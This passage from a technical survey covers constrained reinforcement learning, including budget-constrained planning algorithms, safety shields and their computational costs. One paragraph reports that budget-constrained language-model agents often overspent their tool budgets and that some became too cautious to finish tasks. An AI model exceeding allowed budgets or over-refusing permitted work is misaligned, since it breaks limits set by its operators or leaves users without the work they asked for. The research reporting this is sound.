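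McMahan and Zhu tested the exact method and the approximation on random knapsack problems with one state, two actions, and a cost and reward between 0 and 1 for taking each item. The exact method took about a minute on problems with 15 steps. With ε = 0.1, the approximation took about 2 seconds on problems with 100 steps, for which the exact method might have to handle 2¹⁰⁰ totals.

The one-minute running time probably overstates how long the exact method needs. McMahan and Zhu attribute it to an operation count that grows with *D*², about 32 billion operations, but their refined analysis needs only *D*, or about a million. A faster program's running time would still double with each extra step, so the same problem would appear at longer horizons.

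The 2-second run had a budget of 100, which 100 items costing at most 1 each can never exceed. The time still seems representative. McMahan and Zhu chose a large budget to produce as many totals as possible. By the *H*/ε bound, a tighter budget would give a finer unit but not many more totals, so the time should be similar. A further run with ε = 1 took at most 0.0008 seconds, but its unit was at least 1. Practically every cost therefore rounded down to zero, and the method ignored the budget.

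The approximation can exceed the original budget by up to a fraction ε, so with ε = 0.1, a plan for a £40 limit may spend up to £44. The designer can keep spending within £40 by planning with a budget of *b*/(1 + ε), here £36.36. But the reward is then guaranteed only to match that of the best plan for £36.36, which can be much worse than the best plan for £40 if the valuable delivery is across a bridge that costs £40 to cross.

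In separate tests with up to 50 steps and budgets of 0.1 and 10, the strict and lenient versions earned nearly the same reward, even in the trials where they differed most. The best reward possible within the budget lies between theirs, so both were close to it. But the costs in these tests were random, and McMahan and Zhu had expected rounding to do well on such costs.

### Keeping one budget exactly

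With a single budget, a designer can guarantee that the policy never exceeds the limit and give up only a little reward. McMahan's 2024 polynomial-time method does this by rounding rewards instead of costs and finding the lowest-cost policy that earns at least a given reward.

The agent's state now includes a demand, which is the average reward it still has to earn. When the agent picks an action, it also sets a demand for each possible next state. Suppose the demand is £10, the action earns £2, and two next states are equally likely. The new demands must average at least £8, so they could be £8 and £8, or £16 and £0 if the agent can earn reward at low cost from the first state. The method finds the actions and demands with the lowest cost, and the answer is the largest initial demand that can be met within the budget. Rounding the demands can lose some reward but never makes the method understate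 the cost.

There are exponentially many ways to divide a demand among the next states, so a single decision is itself a knapsack problem. McMahan's method goes through the next states one at a time and keeps only a rounded sum of what they contribute. With *r*max for the largest reward in one step, it comes within ε of the best reward in time

$$O\left(H^7 S^5 A\, r_{\max}^3/\epsilon^3\right)$$

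This is polynomial but very large. For the van with 50 decisions, 1,000 junctions and four exits from each, *H*⁷*S*⁵*A* is about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take a hundred billion years at a billion operations per second. With tolls in whole pounds, the exact method needs about 8 billion operations, or 8 seconds at the same speed. Both figures are upper limits, so real problems may take less, but the comparison suggests that the 2024 method is useful mainly as a proof that the problem is tractable in principle. The 2024 method cannot extend to two hard budgets, because finding any compliant policy is then NP-hard.

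### Several constraints of different kinds

A designer with several constraints therefore has to accept some overspending, at least in the worst case. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives an algorithm for any fixed number of constraints, which may mix hard budgets with limits on averages and probabilities. The algorithm's policy earns at least as much as the best policy that stays within every limit, and it exceeds each limit by at most ε.

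Here the agent carries an allowance for each constraint and divides it among the possible next states. Suppose the allowance is £40, a move costs £10, and two junctions are equally likely to follow. Under a limit on the average, the agent could pass on £60 to one junction and nothing to the other, because the average is still £30. Under a hard budget, neither junction may get more than £30. For a limit on a probability, the designer adds the running total to the state and charges 1 when the total exceeds the limit, so the average charge equals the probability of a breach.

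With Δ for the gap between the largest and smallest cost, the running time is

$$O\left(H^{6m+1} S^{4m+2} A\,\Delta^{3m}/\epsilon^{3m}\right)$$

Each additional constraint multiplies this by *H*⁶*S*⁴(Δ/ε)³. For a toy problem with ten states and ten steps, that factor is ten billion before including the accuracy term, (Δ/ε)³.

McMahan argues that matching lower bounds make these guarantees the best possible unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time solution. The bounds support the need for some overspending, a limit on the size of the costs, and a fixed number of constraints. The proof for the number of constraints uses a version of the Hamiltonian cycle problem, also NP-hard, in which the van need not return to its start. Each junction has its own constraint, which records whether the van has been there. A small tolerance does not help because the van cannot partly visit a junction.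 Every cost is 0 or 1, so the difficulty comes from *m* alone, whereas in the knapsack proof it came from costs with many digits. The bounds do not show that the exponents 6*m* + 1 and 4*m* + 2 are necessary, so a much faster algorithm may exist for two or three constraints.

### Language-model agents with budgets

Recent methods for language models that use outside tools keep the running total but don't use the table of states. The agent in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) has two whole-number budgets, one for tool calls and one for tokens (the pieces of text that the model writes), and it subtracts what it used after each step. A computer could easily list every combination of remaining calls and tokens. For example, an allowance of 20 calls and 10,000 tokens has 210,021 combinations. But the state also includes everything the model has read and written so far, and there are too many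 possible texts to list.

Telling a model how much of its budget remains does not guarantee that it will stay within the limit. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes the remaining budget in the model's input and penalises overspending during training, which discourages breaches but does not rule them out. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, gave models a monetary budget and a price for each tool, and reported the remaining budget after every call. Strong models still overspent often because they kept retrying calls and exploring without making progress. More advanced reasoning models complied better but became too cautious to do the tasks well.

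The paper's own method allows a call only if its price fits the remaining budget and a simulation suggests that the rest of the plan will fit too. The price check takes one comparison per call and is enough by itself to keep the agent within budget, because the agent can always stop and answer for free. The simulation requires running additional models and is meant to keep the agent from spending its money before it has what it needs to answer.

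## Shields computed in advance

Besides a running total, a rule can require the agent to remember how long a valve has been open or how many steps the agent has spent beside a hazard. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a general method for such rules, which produces a shield that looks up each action in a table prepared before deployment.

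The method covers safety rules, meaning rules whose violations always happen at a definite moment, such as "The tank never runs dry." "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety rule, because a late drone might still arrive, but adding a 30-minute deadline makes it one.

### A game against the environment

The designer supplies two automata, each a finite list of states with a table that gives the next state after each event. One automaton tracks compliance with the safety rule. In an experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, for example, a robot may not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, so the automaton needs three states (off the bomb, on it for one step, on it for two) plus a failure state for the third step. The other automaton models what the environment might do, without assigning probabilities.

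The two automata define a game between the agent and the environment. Each state of the game pairs a state of the rule with a state of the environment. In each round, the environment picks an event that the model allows, the agent picks an action, and both automata move to their next states. The agent loses if the rule reaches its failure state. Because the environment plays as an opponent, the agent must avoid failure under unlikely events as well as likely ones.

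One example is a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Opening the valve lets in one to two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The game has 602 states, or about six valve conditions for each litre of water. The finished shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres would not break a rule immediately, but three seconds at two litres a second could fill the tank. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since 3 litres could drain away before the valve could reopen.

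### Removing states until nothing changes

The program finds the safe set by working backwards from failure. Suppose a robot can inspect one of three boilers per step and must inspect each at least once in every three steps. The rule for each boiler counts the steps since its last inspection (0, 1 or 2) and is broken at 3. The three counts together give 27 states, such as 0-1-2.

1. In seven states, at least two boilers are at 2. The robot can only inspect one of them, so another fails at the next step. The program removes these states.
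2. In four more states (1-1-1 and the three arrangements of 1-1-2), every possible inspection leads to a state that the program has just removed. It removes these too.
3. Each of the remaining 16 states has an inspection that leads to another of the 16. The program stops, and these states are the safe set.

The program can avoid rescanning every state in each round by keeping a count of the actions still available in each state. When it finds a dangerous state, it removes the actions that might lead there, and any state whose count falls to zero is also dangerous. Because the program handles each move in the game only once, the construction time is proportional to the size of the game. That size is at most the product of the numbers of rule states, environment states, actions, and events that the environment can choose.

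Alshiekh and colleagues built their shields on a desktop computer. This took less than a second for the tank, 0.6 seconds for a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent, and 2 seconds each for a 9×9 grid with bombs and a simulated car that had to avoid walls. None of these examples had more than two rules, so the times give little indication of how long it would take to build a shield for many rules.

The agent can list the safe actions with up to *A* look-ups in the finished shield and choose one. Or it can propose an action, which the shield checks with one look-up and replaces if it is unsafe. In both cases the shield then uses one more look-up to find its own next state. The work per decision does not grow with the length of the task.

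The shield is also maximally permissive, meaning it blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation. However, training can require more memory because the agent may need to observe the shield's state as well as its own for the usual convergence guarantees to hold. This gives it more states to learn about.

### Tracking twenty rules and foreseeing their conflicts

If there are twenty rules, each with a three-state automaton, monitoring them takes twenty updates per step. Computing their joint safe set may require a game with a state for every combination of automaton states, and there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. With one bit for each of ten actions, the table takes 4.4 gigabytes for every state of the environment, or 4.4 terabytes for an environment with a thousand states.

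Monitoring alone takes less computation because it only detects violations that have already happened. In the boiler example, if the counts are 0-1-1 and the robot inspects the first boiler again, they become 0-2-2. No boiler has failed, so a monitor would detect no violation. Three separate shields, one for each boiler, would also have allowed the move, because the robot can still inspect any one boiler in time. But two boilers now need inspection at the next step, and the robot can only reach one.

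No method is likely to avoid this growth for every list of rules. In *Lower Bounds for Natural Proof Systems*, Kozen (1977) proved that deciding whether there is a sequence of events that several automata all accept is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Such problems are at least as hard as any in NP, and all known methods for them take exponential time in the worst case.

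Adding a deadline by which every automaton must accept turns Kozen's problem into a question about shields. The deadline may be exponentially far away, but a few more small automata, one for each of its digits, can count down to it. The agent can then avoid failure exactly when the original automata all accept a common sequence. A fast method for finding joint safe sets would therefore also solve Kozen's problem quickly.

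Some lists of rules can be much easier to handle. Suppose the robot has twenty boilers and can inspect seven per step. The game has 3.5 billion states, but a state is safe exactly when at most seven boilers are at 2 and at most fourteen are at 1 or 2. The agent can check both conditions in one pass through the twenty counts. This works because the boilers are interchangeable, and it would fail if some were further away than others. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) stores shields as binary decision diagrams, a compressed format that can exploit regularities in a set of states without listing them one by one.

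### When separate shields are enough

Some rules, such as bans on certain states or actions, need no memory. Each ban has a single rule state apart from failure, so adding twenty of them to a game leaves it the same size, and the designer only has to mark more states as unsafe.

Rules with memory can also have separate shields if the rules never conflict. Corsi and colleagues prove that a shield for two rules must choose from the actions that both separate shields allow, and must never reach a state where no such action remains. They illustrate the second requirement with a state that has two exits, each forbidden by a different rule. Each separate shield lets the agent enter because its own rule leaves one exit open, but the agent then cannot leave without breaking a rule.

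Separate shields are therefore enough if they have at least one allowed action in common in every state the agent may reach. A vehicle might have a braking manoeuvre that every shield permits. Two water tanks also qualify if the agent can set both valves independently at every step. With twenty rules of this kind, the designer builds twenty games with three rule states each, for a total of 60 rule states instead of 3.5 billion. Each decision then takes twenty look-ups per action.

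### Rules that change while the agent runs

A shield built in advance is correct only for the rules its designer anticipated. Corsi and colleagues consider a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves through unfamiliar territory. It sees a small square around itself, which their coarsest grid divides into 400 cells. Any cell might contain an obstacle, so there are 400 possible rules of the form "stay out of this cell", and some subset of them applies at each step.

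Corsi and colleagues build 400 shields in advance, one for each cell. At each step, the program takes the shields for the obstacles in view, keeps the actions that all of them allow, and repeatedly removes states with no remaining action until nothing changes. This combines two other approaches. Building a shield for every subset of cells in advance would require 2⁴⁰⁰ shields, a number with 121 digits, while building none in advance would require solving a new game at every step.

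This removal is the same procedure as solving a game from scratch, but it starts with fewer moves because the separate shields have already ruled many out. The table gives the times on a personal computer. The preparation time includes modelling the robot and building the shields.

| Width of a grid cell | Preparation before deployment |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 min 12 s |
| 0.08 | 7 min 15 s |
| 0.06 | 19 min |

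On 70 random navigation problems for each grid, combining the shields took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average. This was almost always faster than solving a new game, and the speedup grew as the grid became finer, reaching a factor of five on the finest. However, the robot's model advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so a robot that waited several seconds for each decision could not move at the modelled speed.

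The rules in this experiment need no memory, so a shield for all the obstacles in view is no larger than a shield for one. The number 2⁴⁰⁰ arises only because the designer does not know which obstacles will appear. In the case of twenty rules with three states each, the designer knows all the rules, but the game for that one set is already large.

Switching from one shield to the next is also risky because an action that is safe under the current shield may lead to a place where the next shield has no safe action. Corsi and colleagues therefore treat everything beyond the visible square as an obstacle. They took this to be sufficient in the first version of their paper, but the revised version gives a counterexample in which a newly visible obstacle leaves the new shield without any safe action at the robot's position. The robot then has to keep following the old shield until a new one has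 a safe action where the robot is. Corsi and colleagues prove that this is safe if the obstacles do not move. In simulations, the robot sometimes got stuck, staying safe but not finishing its task.

### Why no shield is perfect when some risk is acceptable

All of these shields block any action that could lead to a violation, however improbable. If a gust could blow the drone into a building from every cell, the shield would block every action. Designers may then accept a small risk, such as a 1% chance of a crash during a flight. They usually limit the risk over a fixed number of steps, because any constant risk per step makes a crash certain in the long run.

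A simple approach is to allow an action if the agent could still meet the limit by acting as safely as possible afterwards. A program can compute the necessary probabilities in time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. But the agent does not have to act safely afterwards. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which a risky action is acceptable once in four steps, but such a shield allows it at every step. The article still prefers this approach, since the alternative blocks actions because of earlier risks that did the agent no harm.

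Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, ask whether a better shield could avoid the problem. An ideal shield would be safe, meaning that every agent using it stays within the limit, and maximally permissive, meaning that it never changes the behaviour of an agent whose policy already meets the limit. When the limit is zero, the classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has both properties. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a Markov decision process with only five states for which no shield has both.

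Their example can be restated with a van that has a ferry to catch. A coin toss sends the van north or south. Each road has a safe route and a shortcut, and the shortcut always makes the van miss the ferry. The probability of missing the ferry must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut on either road alone meets this limit exactly, but a policy that takes the shortcut on both roads always misses the ferry.

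Suppose a van with this last policy goes north and asks to take the shortcut.

- If the shield refuses, it must also refuse a van that takes only the northern shortcut, because both vans have behaved identically so far. That van was within the limit, so the shield is not maximally permissive.
- If the shield agrees, it has to refuse the southern shortcut on days when the van goes south, or the van would always miss the ferry. It must then also refuse a van that takes only the southern shortcut, which was within the limit too.

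More computation would not help, because whether the van meets the limit depends on what it would do on both roads, and the shield observes only one. The proof would not apply to a shield that could inspect the whole policy, but such a shield would no longer work with an agent whose policy it does not know. A limit of zero avoids the problem because the total risk is zero only if the risk on each road is zero, and the shield can ensure that one road at a time.

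### Shields that give up one of the two properties

Heck and colleagues construct several alternatives. Their optimistic shield works on the assumption that the agent does the safest possible thing on every path it did not take. It keeps a running total of the extra risk:

$$\text{extra risk} = \sum_{h} \Pr(\text{path up to } h)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_h,a_h) - V_{\min}(s_h)\big)$$

Here *V*min is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from the current state, and *Q*min is the lowest achievable after the chosen action. The shield allows the action if the total is no more than the limit minus *V*min at the start. This shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but it is not safe. In the ferry example, the northern shortcut adds ½ × (1 − 0) = ½, which is just within the limit. The shield permits the southern shortcut by the same calculation, so the van can miss the ferry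 every time.

The pessimistic shield instead assumes that the agent takes the most dangerous actions on the other paths, so it blocks both shortcuts. It is safe, but it blocks many policies that would have met the limit.

A better compromise is to decide in advance which risks to allow. The shield could permit the northern shortcut and always forbid the southern one. It would be safe, and it could not allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has a shield of this kind. They work toward it by starting from the classical shield and going through a record of the agent's decisions. They add each decision to the allowed list if even the riskiest policy the list would then permit stays within the limit. The order matters because allowing an unimportant risk early in the record can leave too little room under the limit for a more valuable one.

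The offline version builds the list from a log before deployment. The online version starts without a log and updates the list after each episode (one complete run of the task). Updating it after each step would be unsafe because, on the first day, the van would get permission for the shortcut on whichever road it was on and would certainly miss the ferry. A third version, the memoryless shield, considers only the current state.

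The table shows results for a delivery drone in a model with 1,859 states. The agent had learned to maximise reward without regard to safety, and the limit on crashes was 20%.

| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 20.7% |
| Optimistic | 24.2% | 100% |
| Offline | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Online | 16.0% | 53.8% |
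| Memoryless | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The optimistic shield had almost no effect here (the difference from 24.0% is simulation noise). In a larger drone model it reduced crashes from 91% to 59%, still far above the limit. The offline shield used the whole allowance and permitted three times as many actions as the classical one. It gained nothing with a randomly acting agent in the smaller drone model, probably because such an agent rarely repeats a path and the list applies to particular paths. The memoryless shield did better there, allowing 81% of actions compared with 72%.

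### Speed, memory and the length of an episode

Heck and colleagues used a Python prototype to measure how many decisions per second each shield could check on a single processor core. The times include simulating the environment. The row for "risk limit per action" covers two existing shields that evaluate each action by how much it raises the risk. Like the optimistic shield, they do not guarantee safety. The last column gives the range of extra memory across the four models.

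| Shield | 15 states | 797 states | 1,859 states | 87,000 states | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 2,700 | 2,900 | 2,700 | 2,200 | 1–11 MB |
| Risk limit per action | 2,200 | 3,000 | 2,600 | 2,200 | 1–14 MB |
| Optimistic | 1,900 | 2,400 | 1,800 | 1,500 | 2–10 MB |
| Pessimistic | 1,900 | 2,600 | 2,300 | 1,700 | 2–10 MB |
| Offline | 2,100 | 2,300 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 40–391 MB |
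| Online | 1,800 | 1,600 | 700 | 900 | 72–432 MB |
| Memoryless | 1,800 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 27–194 MB |

The classical shield's time per decision barely grows with the number of states, as expected of a look-up. It rises from 0.37 milliseconds on the smallest model to 0.46 milliseconds on the largest, which has about 5,800 times as many states, and much of that time is probably simulation. Computing the risks in advance took less than a second for each model. The measurements do not include a run without a shield, so they do not give an overhead ratio.

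The offline and online shields do more work at each decision. When an agent chooses its actions at random, the shield has to solve a small linear program to check whether the proposed probabilities are a mixture of choices on its list. The online shield also updates the list. In the 1,859-state model, it took 1.1 milliseconds longer per decision than the classical shield.

The online shield's memory use depends more on the agent's behaviour than on the size of the model, because the shield stores the paths that the agent has taken. It needed 432 megabytes for the model with 1,859 states and 99 for the one with 87,000. In the worst case, the list of stored paths grows in proportion to the number of decisions checked. A memoryless shield, which ignores the path, can use much less memory. In the 797-state model of a device that must serve requests before its battery runs out, the memoryless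 shield needed 27 megabytes and the offline shield 391.

Longer episodes slow the online shield considerably because it has to store and compare longer paths. The table shows how many decisions the shield checked per second.

| Model | 10 steps per episode | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 states | 2,000 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 797 states | 2,300 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 1,859 states | 2,200 | 700 | 300 |
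| 87,000 states | 1,900 | 900 | 500 |

In the 1,859-state model, the time per decision rises from about 0.45 to 3.3 milliseconds as episodes become twenty times as long, so checking a whole episode takes almost 150 times as long. Running more episodes of a fixed length reduces the time per decision. The online shield in the same model made 500 decisions per second over its first 63,000 steps and 800 over two million, because it blocked fewer actions as its list filled up and so had fewer updates to make.

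## Checking the near future at each decision

A shield computed in advance covers every state of its model, including many the agent will never reach. Online shielding analyses only the states the agent could reach in the next *k* steps. It needs no large table and works on maps too large to analyse in full, but it does most of its computation at decision time.

### The risk of each action

The shield lists the states that could follow the present one within *k* steps, then works backwards. Let *R*ⱼ(*s*) be the lowest achievable probability of entering an unsafe state within *j* steps of *s*. It is 1 if *s* itself is unsafe. For other states, *R*₀ is 0 and

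$$R_j(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,R_{j-1}(s')$$

The risk of an action is the same sum for that action alone, with *j* = *k*.

Suppose a drone flying north has a 10% chance of drifting into a cell where even the best move has a 20% chance of hitting a building, and is otherwise safe. The risk of flying north is then 2% over two steps. If flying east has the lowest risk, at 1%, the shield might allow any action with up to twice that risk. The safest action always passes this test, so the agent always has at least one allowed action. With a hard constraint, the shield blocks every action whose risk is above zero, but this guarantees compliance only for the next *k* steps.

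### Exponential growth with depth

With four actions and two possible outcomes for each, every step multiplies the number of branches by eight. There are 32,768 branches at depth five and about a billion at depth ten.

The number is much smaller if different branches lead to the same states. A van in a town with 1,000 junctions can be in at most 1,000 places after each step, so a program that merges repeated states has to consider at most 10,000 over ten steps. Repeats are rarer when a constraint depends on past decisions. With a budget, for example, the state must also include the money already spent. A £40 budget tracked in whole pounds allows 41 possible amounts, which raises the maximum from 10,000 states to 410,000.

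Planning grows in the same way even without constraints. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, give a method for choosing actions when there are too many states to list. From the present state, a simulator tries each action *C* times. It does the same from each resulting state, down to depth *k*, and the program averages the results:

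$$\hat{Q}_k(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\max_{a'}\hat{Q}_{k-1}(s_i,a')$$

Here *s*₁ to *s*_C are the sampled next states, and the estimate at depth zero is 0. The time per decision is O((*AC*)ᵏ), which does not depend on *S*. A sample may include only a tiny fraction of the possible next states, but it can still estimate their average value well enough to choose an action.

The values of *C* and *k* that guarantee a good choice are far too large to use. With four actions, a discount of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 per step and an allowed loss of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, the formulas give a depth of 79 and a running-time bound about 900 digits long. Sampling less at deeper levels reduces the running time to its square root, which is still exponential.

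Kearns and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid exponential growth if its only access to the problem is a simulator. They place a reward at one random leaf of a tree in which each state has two actions. A tree of depth 20 has about a million leaves, and a program must try half of them on average to find the reward. The same argument applies to constraints. If every leaf except one is unsafe, a shield has to find that leaf to confirm that the agent can still comply.

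The overhead ratio therefore depends on how the agent chooses its actions. An agent that already searches a tree can check its constraints in the same tree, so the ratio need not grow with depth, but if the agent uses a trained network, it chooses each action in a fixed time and the ratio grows exponentially with *k*.

*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how long a planning controller and a trained network take per decision in building control. The planner took 4.0 seconds with comfort as a weighted cost and 4.3 seconds with comfort as a constraint, about 8% longer. The trained network took 22 microseconds, about 200,000 times less than the constrained planner. Each solver run was limited to two seconds, which kept both planning times down, so the 8% may understate the difference. Both versions of the planner are fast enough for a building, where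 decisions are 15 minutes apart.

### Timings from a game of Snake

The researchers who proposed online shielding timed it on a two-player version of the video game Snake. Each player steers a snake through corridors and tries to eat all the apples of one colour before the opponent eats those of another. The shield must keep the snake's head from hitting either snake. A snake can turn only at crossings, so while it moves along a corridor, the shield analyses the next crossing and everything the opponent might do in the meantime.

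The researchers timed 200 shield computations and reported results for depths from 10 to 29.

| Look-ahead depth | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
| 20 | Under 1 second | About 3 seconds |
| Close to 30 | Over 10 seconds | Minutes |

The longest times grow by roughly 40% with each extra step. This is far less than the factor of eight in the earlier example, partly because the snakes can turn only at crossings. Even so, a computer ten times as fast could look only about seven steps further in the same time.

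Lengthening the snakes from 10 to 15 had little effect on these times. The number of possible positions grows exponentially with length, because a longer tail can bend at more crossings, but the shield checks only positions the snakes can reach soon. Adding opponents would have a much larger effect, since each one multiplies the worst-case number of states.

An earlier team needed about six hours on a notebook computer to build an offline shield of depth 10 for a similar game on a map of comparable size. Even at one second per decision, online shielding would take 21,600 decisions to use that much time. An offline shield could therefore need less total computation over a long deployment, if its table fits in memory. The researchers estimate that building one with a depth close to 30 would take days.

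They also acknowledge that online shielding has no guaranteed maximum computation time. The agent may reach the next crossing before the analysis finishes, so it needs a safe way to wait. They recommend the method only where the average time between decisions exceeds the average analysis time. If the agent has to decide at every step, it has almost no idle time for the analysis, and the number of states to analyse also grows much faster.

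Medical treatment can leave enough time for predictive checks. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports total run times for simulated diabetes care of 2 to 11 seconds without a shield and 84 to 434 seconds with a predictive shield, even though the shield intervened in only a minority of decisions. A shield with fixed rules was much faster than the predictive one. The paper suggests that the delay may be acceptable because clinical decisions are infrequent.

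If the agent's sensors are unreliable, the shield also has to consider several possible present states. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) compares shields for such agents. On one task, a shield that tracked a single estimate of the situation took 9.4 microseconds per call, one that used sampling took 21.2 milliseconds, and one that solved linear programs took 83.1 milliseconds. On a harder task, sampling took 384 milliseconds and the linear programs were infeasible.

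Language models can make even a shallow search slow. *SafeBranch* (2026) tests, for comparison, a method that uses a language model to propose actions for a household robot, simulates each action, and uses the same model to score the result for safety. To keep the overhead manageable, the method considers only two actions and looks one step ahead.

### How far ahead is far enough

A shield that checks only a few steps ahead may detect a danger too late for the agent to avoid it, as with the van and the island bridge.

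*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of lookahead depth in five small environments. Its shield allows an action if the agent can then keep the risk over the next *k* steps to 5% or less. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In "gravity", it must visit checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. The table shows how often the final policies were unsafe.

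| Look-ahead depth | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

In crossroads, a shield of depth 75 was no safer than one of depth 6. In gravity, safety improved gradually, but the agent lost almost all of its reward. The other three environments showed little change. In one of them, episodes last only 20 steps, so looking further ahead makes no difference. The unsafe share can exceed 5% because, as Heck and colleagues showed, limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk.

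The Snake researchers suggest looking further ahead than the distance between neighbouring decision points. In crossroads this means a depth of more than 100, which is enough. In gravity the agent decides at every step, so a depth of two would satisfy the rule, but nearly half of the episodes were unsafe even at depth six.

These environments have at most 2,000 states, so a search 200 steps ahead reaches the same states repeatedly, which keeps the computation manageable. In larger environments, a designer can train a network to predict the risk over the next *k* steps instead of searching. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) tests such a network at depths of 1, 10, 25 and 50 under random disturbances. A depth of 1 did not cover enough future steps, while a depth of 50 often made the agent's behavior too cautious, which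 lowered rewards and sometimes success rates. A depth of 25 gave the most consistent results.

### Following one backup plan instead of a tree

The exponential growth comes from searching for a safe continuation among all possible ones. If the designer supplies a backup plan, such as braking to a halt, the program only has to check that this plan would still work. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, turns this idea into a shield for systems whose behaviour is known and not random:

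1. Simulate the action that the learned policy proposes.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup plan for up to *k* steps.
3. If the plan reaches a state where the agent can safely remain, without breaking a rule on the way, carry out the proposed action. Otherwise, follow the backup plan.

For the van, the backup plan could be to drive straight back to the depot. Crossing the bridge and returning costs £16, so if the van has £12 left, the shield rejects the crossing after simulating one route.

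Bastani proves by induction that the agent stays safe. The agent starts in a state from which the backup plan works. If the proposed action passes the check, the plan also works from the next state. If the action fails, the agent takes the next step of the backup plan, which works from the current state.

The time per decision grows linearly with *k*. A backup plan of 100 steps needs about 100 simulated steps, whereas a tree of the same depth with eight branches per step would have about 2 × 10^90 paths. The work also grows linearly with the number of constraints, because the program checks each constraint along only one path. However, the designer must find one plan that satisfies every constraint.

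Unlike online shielding, this check can also have a strict time limit. If it does not finish in time, the program treats the action as unsafe and the agent follows the backup plan.

Bastani tested the method, with a backup plan of up to 100 steps, on a cart that has to move while balancing a pole. The learned policy had trained on runs of 200 steps. In runs of 1,000 steps, it was almost never safe without the shield but always safe with it. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the approach to systems with random behaviour.

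The main disadvantage is excessive caution. These methods may override an action because the backup plan would fail, even if continuing with the original plan would be safe (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *Backup-Based Safety Filters*). Suppose a robot is crossing a road well ahead of a car, and its backup plan is to stop. Stopping after one more step would leave the robot in the car's path, so the shield intervenes, although the robot could have reached the other side.

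A method called gatekeeper reduces this problem by considering several possible times for the robot to switch to the backup plan and choosing the latest safe one. With 50 possible switching times and a backup plan of 100 steps, this takes at most 7,500 simulated steps. The computation still grows polynomially, and a computer can check the switching times in parallel.

Backup plans also tend not to account for the task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that repeatedly retreat from an obstacle instead of going around it. When the learned policy's action fails the check, the paper's method runs a short tree search for a high-reward route on which the backup plan works at every step. If the search finds none, the agent follows the backup plan.

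The depth of this search affects reward but not safety, because the backup check provides the guarantee. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, given enough search, the loss from imperfect recovery shrinks exponentially with depth, but the amount of search can also grow exponentially. In their tests, a depth of one did not work. The search ran only when the shield intervened, and at a depth of five it took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised Python. Over eight environments with moving obstacles, the shield intervened about 21 times per episode on average, compared with 90 for the ordinary method, because the agent also learned from the planned routes.

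### Models learned during use

All of these checks need a model, and an agent may have to learn part of it while acting. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows which states can follow each action but not how likely they are. The agent estimates these probabilities from experience, and the program periodically recomputes the shield for the whole model. These updates take the most computation, but between them the agent can look up its allowed actions.

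Brorholt and colleagues found that more frequent updates did not reliably improve safety, and that no single interval worked best in every environment. Updating every 2,000 episodes instead of every 250 lowered the share of unsafe episodes from 12.9% to 7.0% in a simulation of aircraft avoiding collisions, but raised it from 0% to 8.2% in the gravity environment.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) avoids recomputing the shield by proving safety in advance for a family of models. At runtime, the program estimates which models fit the observations and evaluates a formula to check each action. The total overhead during training never exceeded 15%, but designing such a shield for a realistic family of models often requires expert knowledge of the domain.

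*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) instead has the agent learn how safe whole sequences of actions are. The agent then needs no look-ahead, complete model or backup plan, but its safety depends on how accurately it has learned this.

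## Searching for plans under constraints

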